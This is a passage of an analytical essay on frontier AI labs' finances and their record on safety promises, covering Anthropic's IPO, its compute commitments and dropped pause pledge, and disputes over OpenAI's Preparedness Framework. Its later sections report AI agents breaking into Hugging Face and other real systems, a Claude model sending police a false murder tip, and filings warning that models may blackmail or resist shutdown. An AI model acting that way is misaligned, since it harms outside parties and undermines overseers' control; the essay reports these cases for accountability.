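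Anthropic's IPO price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). In Anthropic's video for investors, Amodei said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". The promise is conditional and uses the same vague "we" that Altman used in 2021.

A lab can also borrow, or have someone else borrow for it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, a chip designer, guarantees $29 billion of it.

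Much of the capacity comes through long contracts with data centre owners. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it never uses the computers. It pays only as each company delivers the capacity, so if a data centre is late, Anthropic pays later. Some other contracts are easier to cancel. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity until May 2029, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

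The cloud companies have to build before they get paid. At the start of 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Google's parent, Alphabet, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. By June, Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's biggest investors. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, argues that a pause at Anthropic could therefore cause trouble with its suppliers and shareholders at once.

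OpenAI's commitments were even larger relative to its sales. In November 2025, Altman wrote on X that they totaled about $1.4 trillion over eight years. At the time, he expected annualized revenue to reach a little over $20 billion by the end of the year. *The Information* later reported revenue of about $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, close to that pace.

### What Anthropic earns and what it owes

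Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). In 2026 it took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Growth from one quarter to the next slowed from 144% to 47%, which is still very fast for a company of this size.

Anthropic's operating profit, which excludes interest, tax and changes in the value of its financial instruments, has been less steady. The company made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to the cost of renting computing capacity at short notice.

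A much bigger number, a net loss of $104 billion over nine months, is mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money with convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed the noteholders. Accountants record that increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company (CNBC, quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Anthropic S-1*).

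The figures for Anthropic's compute commitments, meaning its contracts to pay for computing in future years, vary confusingly:

- A draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September listed $518 billion, as Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, noted.
- When the public filing appeared on 26 October, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, written with Sebastian Herrera, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases included.
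- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion.
- An amended filing on 2 November gave $895.4 billion, and another on 10 November gave $900.9 billion.

Part of the gap comes from what each figure includes. The lowest figures leave out some or all of the leases, while the last two cover every purchase and lease obligation, a small part of which is unrelated to computing. The commitments also seem to have grown between filings. Anthropic's agreement with Google stood at about $114.5 billion in October and was nearly $7 billion larger a week later.

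### Why a fixed bill punishes delay

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. Kahn and Herrera found that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of them can use less or leave with little or no notice. By June, customers had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

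Suppose a lab's revenue grows by 15% a quarter because it keeps releasing better models. If the lab holds back a model and growth stops for one quarter before resuming at the old rate, revenue in every later quarter will be 13% lower than it would have been, since 1 ÷ 1.15 is about 0.87. If revenue had been growing by 47% a quarter, the same delay would reduce later revenue by 32%. The computing bill stays the same in both cases.

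A delay therefore costs a lab most when it is growing fastest. If sales are growing fast because the models are improving fast, the lab's safety researchers also have the most new behaviour to study at that time.

Ordering too little capacity is dangerous too. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei explained that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it can't pay. He said that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. The $5 billion of short-term contracts in the third quarter suggests that it had been too cautious.

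### Can revenue catch up with the bill?

A rough calculation shows how much depends on growth. Spread evenly over eight years, $895 billion comes to about $112 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If revenue grows at a rate *g* each quarter, it catches up with the bill after the smallest whole number of quarters *n* for which

68 × (1 + *g*)ⁿ ≥ 112.

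The real payments are less even. The November amendment put $70.7 billion of them in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion includes the first twelve months, payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, then fall to about $30 billion a year unless Anthropic signs more contracts.

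If Anthropic's revenue only matched a computing bill of $117 billion, nothing would be left for salaries or other expenses. In the first half of 2026, computing took 48% of the company's revenue. To keep that share with a bill of this size, it would need about $244 billion a year in revenue.

| Quarterly growth | Quarters to reach $112 billion a year (even split) | Quarters to reach $117 billion a year (actual schedule) | Quarters to reach $244 billion a year |
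|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 15% | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 5% | 11 | 12 | 27 |

If revenue grew at 47% or 15%, it would match the $117 billion bill by the time the bill arrived, but at 5% growth it would not catch up until the third quarter of 2029.

The example treats growth and computing as separate, but a lab needs computing capacity to serve new customers, so some of the spending on it pays for itself. The example also leaves out price cuts, which Anthropic warned investors about; new contracts, which Mowshowitz thinks the company will need; and the money Anthropic already has.

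Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash before the flotation, which added roughly $79 billion, for a total of $210 billion. If its revenue grew 5% a quarter, it would take in about $461 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030, slightly more than all the commitments for that period. With no growth, it would take in $289 billion, leaving a gap of about $163 billion. Anthropic could fill that gap with its cash, but it would have less than $50 billion left for more than four years of salaries and other costs.

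So the existing contracts alone don't force Anthropic to race, at least before 2031 and as long as it keeps its customers. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* overstates its case when it describes these contracts as "written around the brake never being pulled".

### Shareholders expect more than suppliers do

The essay is more persuasive about the share price. It cites an estimate from PitchBook, a financial data company, that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. Reaching that range would take revenue growth of about 11% to 13% a quarter, starting from the third quarter of 2026. In November, investors valued the company at 50% more than that May figure. If Anthropic grew by 5% a quarter, it could pay its suppliers, but its share price could still collapse.

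Gruber thinks Anthropic's $1.5 trillion price makes sense only for someone who expects the company to build a "godlike super intelligence" before anyone else. That seems too strong, since the price is about 22 times the company's annualized revenue, which had grown more than tenfold in a year. But investors have paid for several more years of very fast growth.

Ordinary shareholders can't order Anthropic to deliver growth. Under the arrangements described on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. But ordinary shareholders can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and keep staff who own shares.

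Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, and its shares rose. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* had offered a possible reason months earlier: "the market prices the safety it can see". Customers and investors had just seen Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's demands, and its value rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. They could also see a publicly announced delay, but they would not credit a lab for quietly deciding not to start a training run.

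A six-week delay would also lose little revenue. If growth of 15% a quarter stopped for six weeks, later revenue would be about 6% lower. If one lab's growth stopped for a year, the shorter of the two periods Amodei has in mind for the whole field, its later revenue would be about 43% lower. The rise in Anthropic's shares is therefore weak evidence of how investors would treat a delay long enough to matter for safety. The loss would be much smaller if every lab slowed down together, because customers would have no better model to switch to.

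### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic warns investors on the cover of its prospectus that it must balance their financial interests against its public mission and the interests of the people it affects. Anyone who buys the shares therefore accepts that the company may give up some profit for safety.

Anthropic also warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and that its models might blackmail people or resist being shut down. The risk section of its filing fills 90 pages (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*) and runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

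The length of the risk disclosures is a poor measure of candour, because shareholders can sue over risks that a company failed to disclose, so lawyers include everything they can think of. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic said little about the risks to people other than investors. This is partly a complaint about the law, since a prospectus exists to protect investors. He suggests that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

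Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission but otherwise sound as normal as possible. On pacing, he understood Anthropic to be offering embedded evaluators on its own, while everything else depended on the rest of the industry. If he is right, Anthropic did more than it had told investors to expect when it delayed training on its own a month later.

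His most important finding concerns recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", which he describes as Anthropic's core business plan. He says the company told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved this. Yet eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei asked Congress to restrict the same process.

The two positions are consistent if Anthropic needs the loop only because its rivals are building it too. Amodei had also called for pacing in September, so investors had fair warning. Still, Anthropic has made it harder to stop alone by telling shareholders it can't compete without closing the loop, regardless of what its contracts allow. This is the best evidence in the prospectus that the growth promise puts pressure on the safety promise.

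### Has the promised growth come?

It is too early to check the boldest promises. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 years would start only once powerful AI existed, and the economic doublings that Musk endorsed are forecast for the 2030s. But some nearer-term claims can already be checked.

Altman's claim that AI gets about ten times cheaper every year has held up. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Anthropic's sales suggest that use has also grown, as Altman expected.

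The effect on the whole economy is much harder to find. Growth of 10% a year would be obvious, since the present rate is about 2%. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion of output a year, so the extra eight percentage points would be worth about $2.4 trillion in the first year. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion is about 0.2% of American output. Even if all its customers were American and gained five dollars for every dollar they paid, the benefit would be about 1% of output. To raise growth to 10%, AI would have to add about seven times that much new output every year.

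Total output can also be misleading in the short run. Spending on a new data centre counts towards it immediately, before the computers have made anyone more productive. A country could therefore grow faster during the build-out because of this spending alone.

Surveys of companies help explain why the gains are still small. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of the companies it surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The surveys cover different companies, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. McKinsey's figure also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so profits could have grown at the companies that were already gaining.

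### More code, not much more software

AI should show results first in programming, because the models are good at it and programmers adopted them early. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

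A bottleneck could explain much of the difference. Writing code is only part of producing a release, since somebody also has to decide what to build, review the code and test it. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes

0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the original time, so the team can finish about 30% more releases. If AI made coding instantaneous, the team could still finish only about 56% more, until something sped up the rest of the work.

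The bottleneck may not last. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) describes a firm that ordered its 802 developers to double their output with AI. The developers doubled the number of code changes they proposed, and the share that colleagues later reversed did not rise. If AI also learns to review code well, releases could catch up. Low downloads would remain a problem, because people have only so much use for new software.

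### Young workers

AI may already be hurting some young workers' job prospects. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. The bank found no discernible fall in total headcount.

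It is hard to know how much of this AI caused. The French decline began around the time ChatGPT came out, before the models could do much of a junior employee's work and while interest rates were rising quickly. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

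In May 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs by 2030. A 19% gap in the most exposed jobs is well short of that, but the harm would fall on people who have had little benefit in return. When companies don't hire, nobody gets a redundancy payment, and the people who missed out may never know that AI was the reason.

### Science and medicine

The builders' promises look most realistic in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. Decades' worth of discovery has now happened within a few months in one field, and anyone who dismissed that possibility has to explain why.

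But mathematicians don't need laboratories, patients or permission, and computers can check many of their proofs. In medicine, the new uses of AI are much more modest. In October 2026, Utah began a trial that lets an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, and the AI can prescribe only a short list of topical treatments.

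Amodei expected obstacles like these and has admitted that the big benefits are still to come. But the timing is awkward for Anthropic, because its heaviest payments fall between late 2027 and the end of 2030, and a drug that AI discovered today would probably be in clinical trials for much of that period.

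## Have the safety commitments been kept?

The promised cures may be years away, but many of the safety promises have already come due. This table lists the main ones that an outsider can check. "Withdrawn" means the company dropped the promise before it had to act on it.

| Company | Promise | What happened | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 companies | Eight commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting (from July 2023) | By the end of 2024, public evidence covered 53% of the details on average | Partly kept; low, because much of the evidence is private |
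| OpenAI | A fifth of its computing capacity for long-term safety research (July 2023) | It dissolved the team within a year, and insiders said the capacity never came | Probably broken; medium |
| OpenAI | Safeguards against misbehaviour by models with a "High" cybersecurity rating | It released GPT-5.3-Codex without them in February 2026 | Disputed; medium |
| OpenAI | A halt to development at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards | It released a Critical model in September 2026 with stronger protections | Unclear; low |
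| Anthropic | A pause if its safeguards fall behind its models (September 2023) | It dropped the promise in February 2026 | Withdrawn; high |
| Anthropic | Tests for the fourth safety level before it trains a third-level model (September 2023) | It reached the third level in May 2025 and left higher levels "largely undefined" | Not kept as first written; medium |
| Anthropic | No use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | It refused the Pentagon's demands in early 2026 | Kept; high |
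| Google | New safety tests when an upgrade makes a model much more capable | It upgraded Gemini's "Deep Think" mode in February 2026 without publishing new results | Disputed; medium |
| xAI | A safety framework by February 2025 (May 2024) | It published a draft on time and a fuller version in August | Late; high |
| xAI | No release of a model that lies more than half the time on a set test (August 2025) | It released one a week later | Broken as written; high |

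### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed in September and Apple followed a year later, but xAI did not sign.

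Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. Two of them independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. The companies' average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Meta scored 66.7% and Apple 13.3%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where eleven scored zero.

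These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero on security. Other rules were generous, such as one that let a company that made no images or audio pass the items on watermarking them. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models.

Nothing on the list required a company to hold back a model. OpenAI's high score therefore doesn't contradict the accusations against it, which mostly concern promises that would have slowed it down.

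### Late frameworks and missing reports

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leading labs promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. They said they would set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and, in the extreme case, would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes xAI's safety policy, using records from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to the labs' policies. xAI's first draft of the policy was mostly placeholders. The fuller version, six months late, barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. It later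 released another model that lied 49% of the time.

Google's case is less clear. Its framework requires new evaluations when an upgrade brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, its upgraded Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think users had already been using the new model. If so, Google may have tested that model properly but left the public with a report on a different one.

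Gaps like this were already common. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Google published one some weeks after the release. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Releasing a tested model before its report is ready does less harm than releasing an untested one, but outsiders can't tell which has happened until the report is published.

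### A fifth of OpenAI's computers

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It committed 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024, both team leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported in Fortune that month that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

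Altman wrote in August 2024 that OpenAI would still give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. This may not be a bigger promise than the original pledge, because "safety work" can include the filters and tests that any commercial product needs. OpenAI could still meet the original pledge before July 2027, because a fifth of its 2023 capacity is a small part of what it has now. Without figures from the company, outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping either promise.

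### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) based its first responsible scaling policy on the rules that laboratories follow for dangerous germs. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and placed Anthropic's models at the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it greatly increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

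The pause was supposed to work like this:

1. Anthropic would test each model in training every time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that the same ability would have required without better training methods.
2. The tests would trigger early, leaving a sixfold margin before the dangerous level.
3. If a test triggered and the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue.
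4. If they were not ready, it would stop training until they were, unless closer study showed that the test had been too cautious.

Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state rushing towards an imminent catastrophe, but ordinary competition did not qualify. According to a footnote, if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

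Anthropic advertised its commitment to pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which it wrote for the British government, called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Hubinger replied that they were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

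By then Anthropic had loosened some of the terms. In October 2024 it admitted to a few small lapses, including finishing a round of tests three days late, and extended the testing interval from three months to six, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). It also widened the exception to cover rivals that were about to pass a threshold without similar safeguards. In May 2025, just as it began using ASL-3 safeguards, it ruled that their security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, though this may have been a realistic judgement.

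### What replaced the pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3 and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still requires a delay in two situations, both involving a model that could greatly speed up AI research or similar work:

- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead.
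- *Every competitor is careful.* If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until it matches them.

Version 3 requires no delay in a close race where at least one company is careless, which is the situation that most worries people. That situation may also be the most likely, since the leading American labs are so close together. Anthropic remains free to pause, as it made clear in an April update. The training delay it announced in November was therefore voluntary under the policy.

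Anthropic has replaced the pause with a report on its models' overall risks, published every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it says "are not hard commitments". Outside experts must review the risk report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important details. The company also promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, whatever its rivals do.

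### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had partly worked. Having to meet ASL-3 had pushed its staff to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic also said three things had gone wrong.

Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that their risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. And the higher safety levels might require protection against the best state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible".

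Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, gave another reason. The old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher), because a model that had them could bring the company to a halt. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Still, a rule that rewards a company for not finding danger is a bad one, and a stricter penalty would make it worse unless someone outside the company did the testing.

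Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they disliked the new policy at first, mainly because Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They changed their minds after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it thought this would leave less careful companies in front, and Williams and Freund had never expected it to pause. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but this would have tempted it to understate the extra risk from its own models. They thought the third option, dropping the promise openly, was the best.

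They also thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. That promise would have cost little compared with a pause, and rivals' behaviour would have been no excuse for breaking it.

### The price of taking back a promise

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its promise, and he thanked the company for saying so in advance. But he argues that it should still face consequences, even if the promise was a mistake, because Anthropic benefited when people relied on it. Some took jobs at Anthropic because of the promise, and some critics accepted that the company would keep building more powerful models because it had agreed to stop at a certain point.

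If a company can drop a promise without consequences whenever keeping it becomes expensive, nobody has a reason to believe the next one, and labs that want to slow down together will need to believe each other. Mowshowitz also sees a pattern, after the earlier dispute over whether Anthropic had promised not to advance AI capabilities. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long and costly pause.

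Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. But he wants people to judge each change on its merits. He argues that companies will be afraid to correct bad rules if people treat every revision as dishonourable.

Both men have a point, but Karnofsky's argument is stronger for future policies than for this one. A company that wants the freedom to revise its rules can describe them as provisional from the start. Anthropic reserved the right to change the policy, but it also spent two years telling people about the pause.

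### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's version of a responsible scaling policy is its Preparedness Framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" on the framework (Fortune (2026)). A "high" rating means that the model might help someone cause serious harm.

A High rating calls for safeguards against people who would misuse the model and against the model itself, in case it deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against the model itself.

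*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed. The Midas Project replied that the tests were only rough proxies for autonomy, as OpenAI accepted, and that the company should have clarified the rule before the release. Two outside critics, Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, thought the wording was already clear.

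The safety report that OpenAI published with the model contains evidence for both sides. The model completed 80% of a set of simulated attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But this improvement doesn't prove that the model had reached the relevant level, and it solved none of another set of multi-stage attacks run by the security firm Irregular.

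Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely deceived anyone but was much better than earlier models at sabotage when told to attempt it. Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI used an argument of that kind to justify leaving out the extra safeguards.

OpenAI also handled two similar doubts differently. It could not rule out that the model had reached High for cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High as a precaution. It had no definitive test of long-range autonomy either, but it assumed that the model fell short. The framework may have allowed this, but a company that wanted to be safe could have applied the extra safeguards anyway and debated the wording later.

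### How California makes a company answerable

A few months earlier, this dispute would have threatened only OpenAI's reputation. In January 2026 a California law, SB 53, took effect, and it gives a lab's own promises some legal force:

1. A large AI company must publish a framework explaining how it will prevent catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
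2. It must follow that framework and must not mislead people about whether it does.
3. If it fails, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. The maximum penalty for one violation would equal about 23 minutes of OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so if OpenAI lost, a finding against it would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

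The law lets each company decide what goes in its framework. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that complying amounts to choosing a voluntary safety plan and being honest about it. That is a low standard, but it bars a company from advertising one set of rules and secretly following another.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this document is much less detailed than the responsible scaling policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. Anthropic had supported the law, but it kept its strongest promise, the pause, in the voluntary scaling policy, which the law does not cover. Legislators could close this gap by setting minimum contents for the frameworks or by holding companies to every safety policy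 they advertise.

### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which raised a more serious question about the Preparedness Framework. The framework's Critical level, which is above High, covers models that can attack many well-defended systems without human guidance. Under the framework, OpenAI would "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security standards.

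Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts thought the models had already crossed this line. Johnston agreed, but admitted that the wording left room for dispute, since it requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels". He also pointed out that the models had worked alone for days, so OpenAI could hardly use the defence it had offered for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, but promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

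On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI had strengthened the protections against harmful cyberattacks and planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first.

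OpenAI deserves credit for announcing the danger before the release. But four weeks is a short time to write safeguards for the most dangerous category in the framework and check that they work. The promise to "halt further development" was also weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could resume once it had specified the safeguards. To judge whether OpenAI kept the promise, an outsider would need to know whether work on Astra stopped in August and what standard OpenAI had written by the time work resumed.

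### A promise Anthropic kept

Within days of dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic kept another promise under much more pressure. It held to its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of government systems.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the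 case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

That reasoning could make similar promises harder to keep. A lab can enforce limits on its models only if it keeps some control over them after the sale, and the government has now persuaded a court that such control is dangerous.

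This is the best evidence that a frontier lab will keep a promise when doing so could harm its business. The direct financial loss was small, since the Pentagon contract was a tiny part of Anthropic's business. Defying the government was a much bigger risk, and nobody could have known in February that investors would respond so well. But refusing one customer is easier than letting every rival get ahead, and Anthropic's conduct that month suggests that it is more willing to give up business for its principles than to give up its place at the frontier.

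### Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's dismissals

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Mistakes in the test setup had given the models internet access while they believed they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and ignored signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

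More cases followed in October, including one in which a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip…* (October 2026). In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised that at ASL-3 it would monitor internal use for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions" and respond promptly. Version 3 of the policy had replaced that wording before the tip, so this was not a clear breach, but it was the kind of failure the earlier promise was meant to prevent. Anthropic published these cases itself and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

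On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak said that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he communicated with it.

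Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something the rules forbid. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the messages. But less than a month earlier, Altman had promised to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI. Evaluators depend on staff who will tell them where to look, and the three wrote in their letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, it now has to persuade the remaining staff that they can safely speak to evaluators.

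### When is it fair to change a promise?

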